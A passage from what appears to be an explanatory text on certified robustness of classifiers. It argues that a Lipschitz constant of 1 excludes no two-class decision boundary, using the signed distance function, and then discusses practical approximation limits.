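For two classes, a global ceiling on the Lipschitz constant also excludes fewer classifiers than it seems to. Béthune and colleagues consider the signed distance function, which gives each input's distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. However complicated the boundary is, this function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes the same predictions as the original classifier. Its certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so for network A it would certify 0.82 at $(1,1)$ instead of 0.50.

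Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant to 1 therefore rules out no decision boundary and need not reduce any certified radius. In practice, a constrained network may be too small to approximate the signed distance function closely, or training may fail to find a close approximation. The gap between ordinary and certified accuracy does not by itself measure these failures, because some correctly classified images may lie too close to even the best available boundary to be certified.
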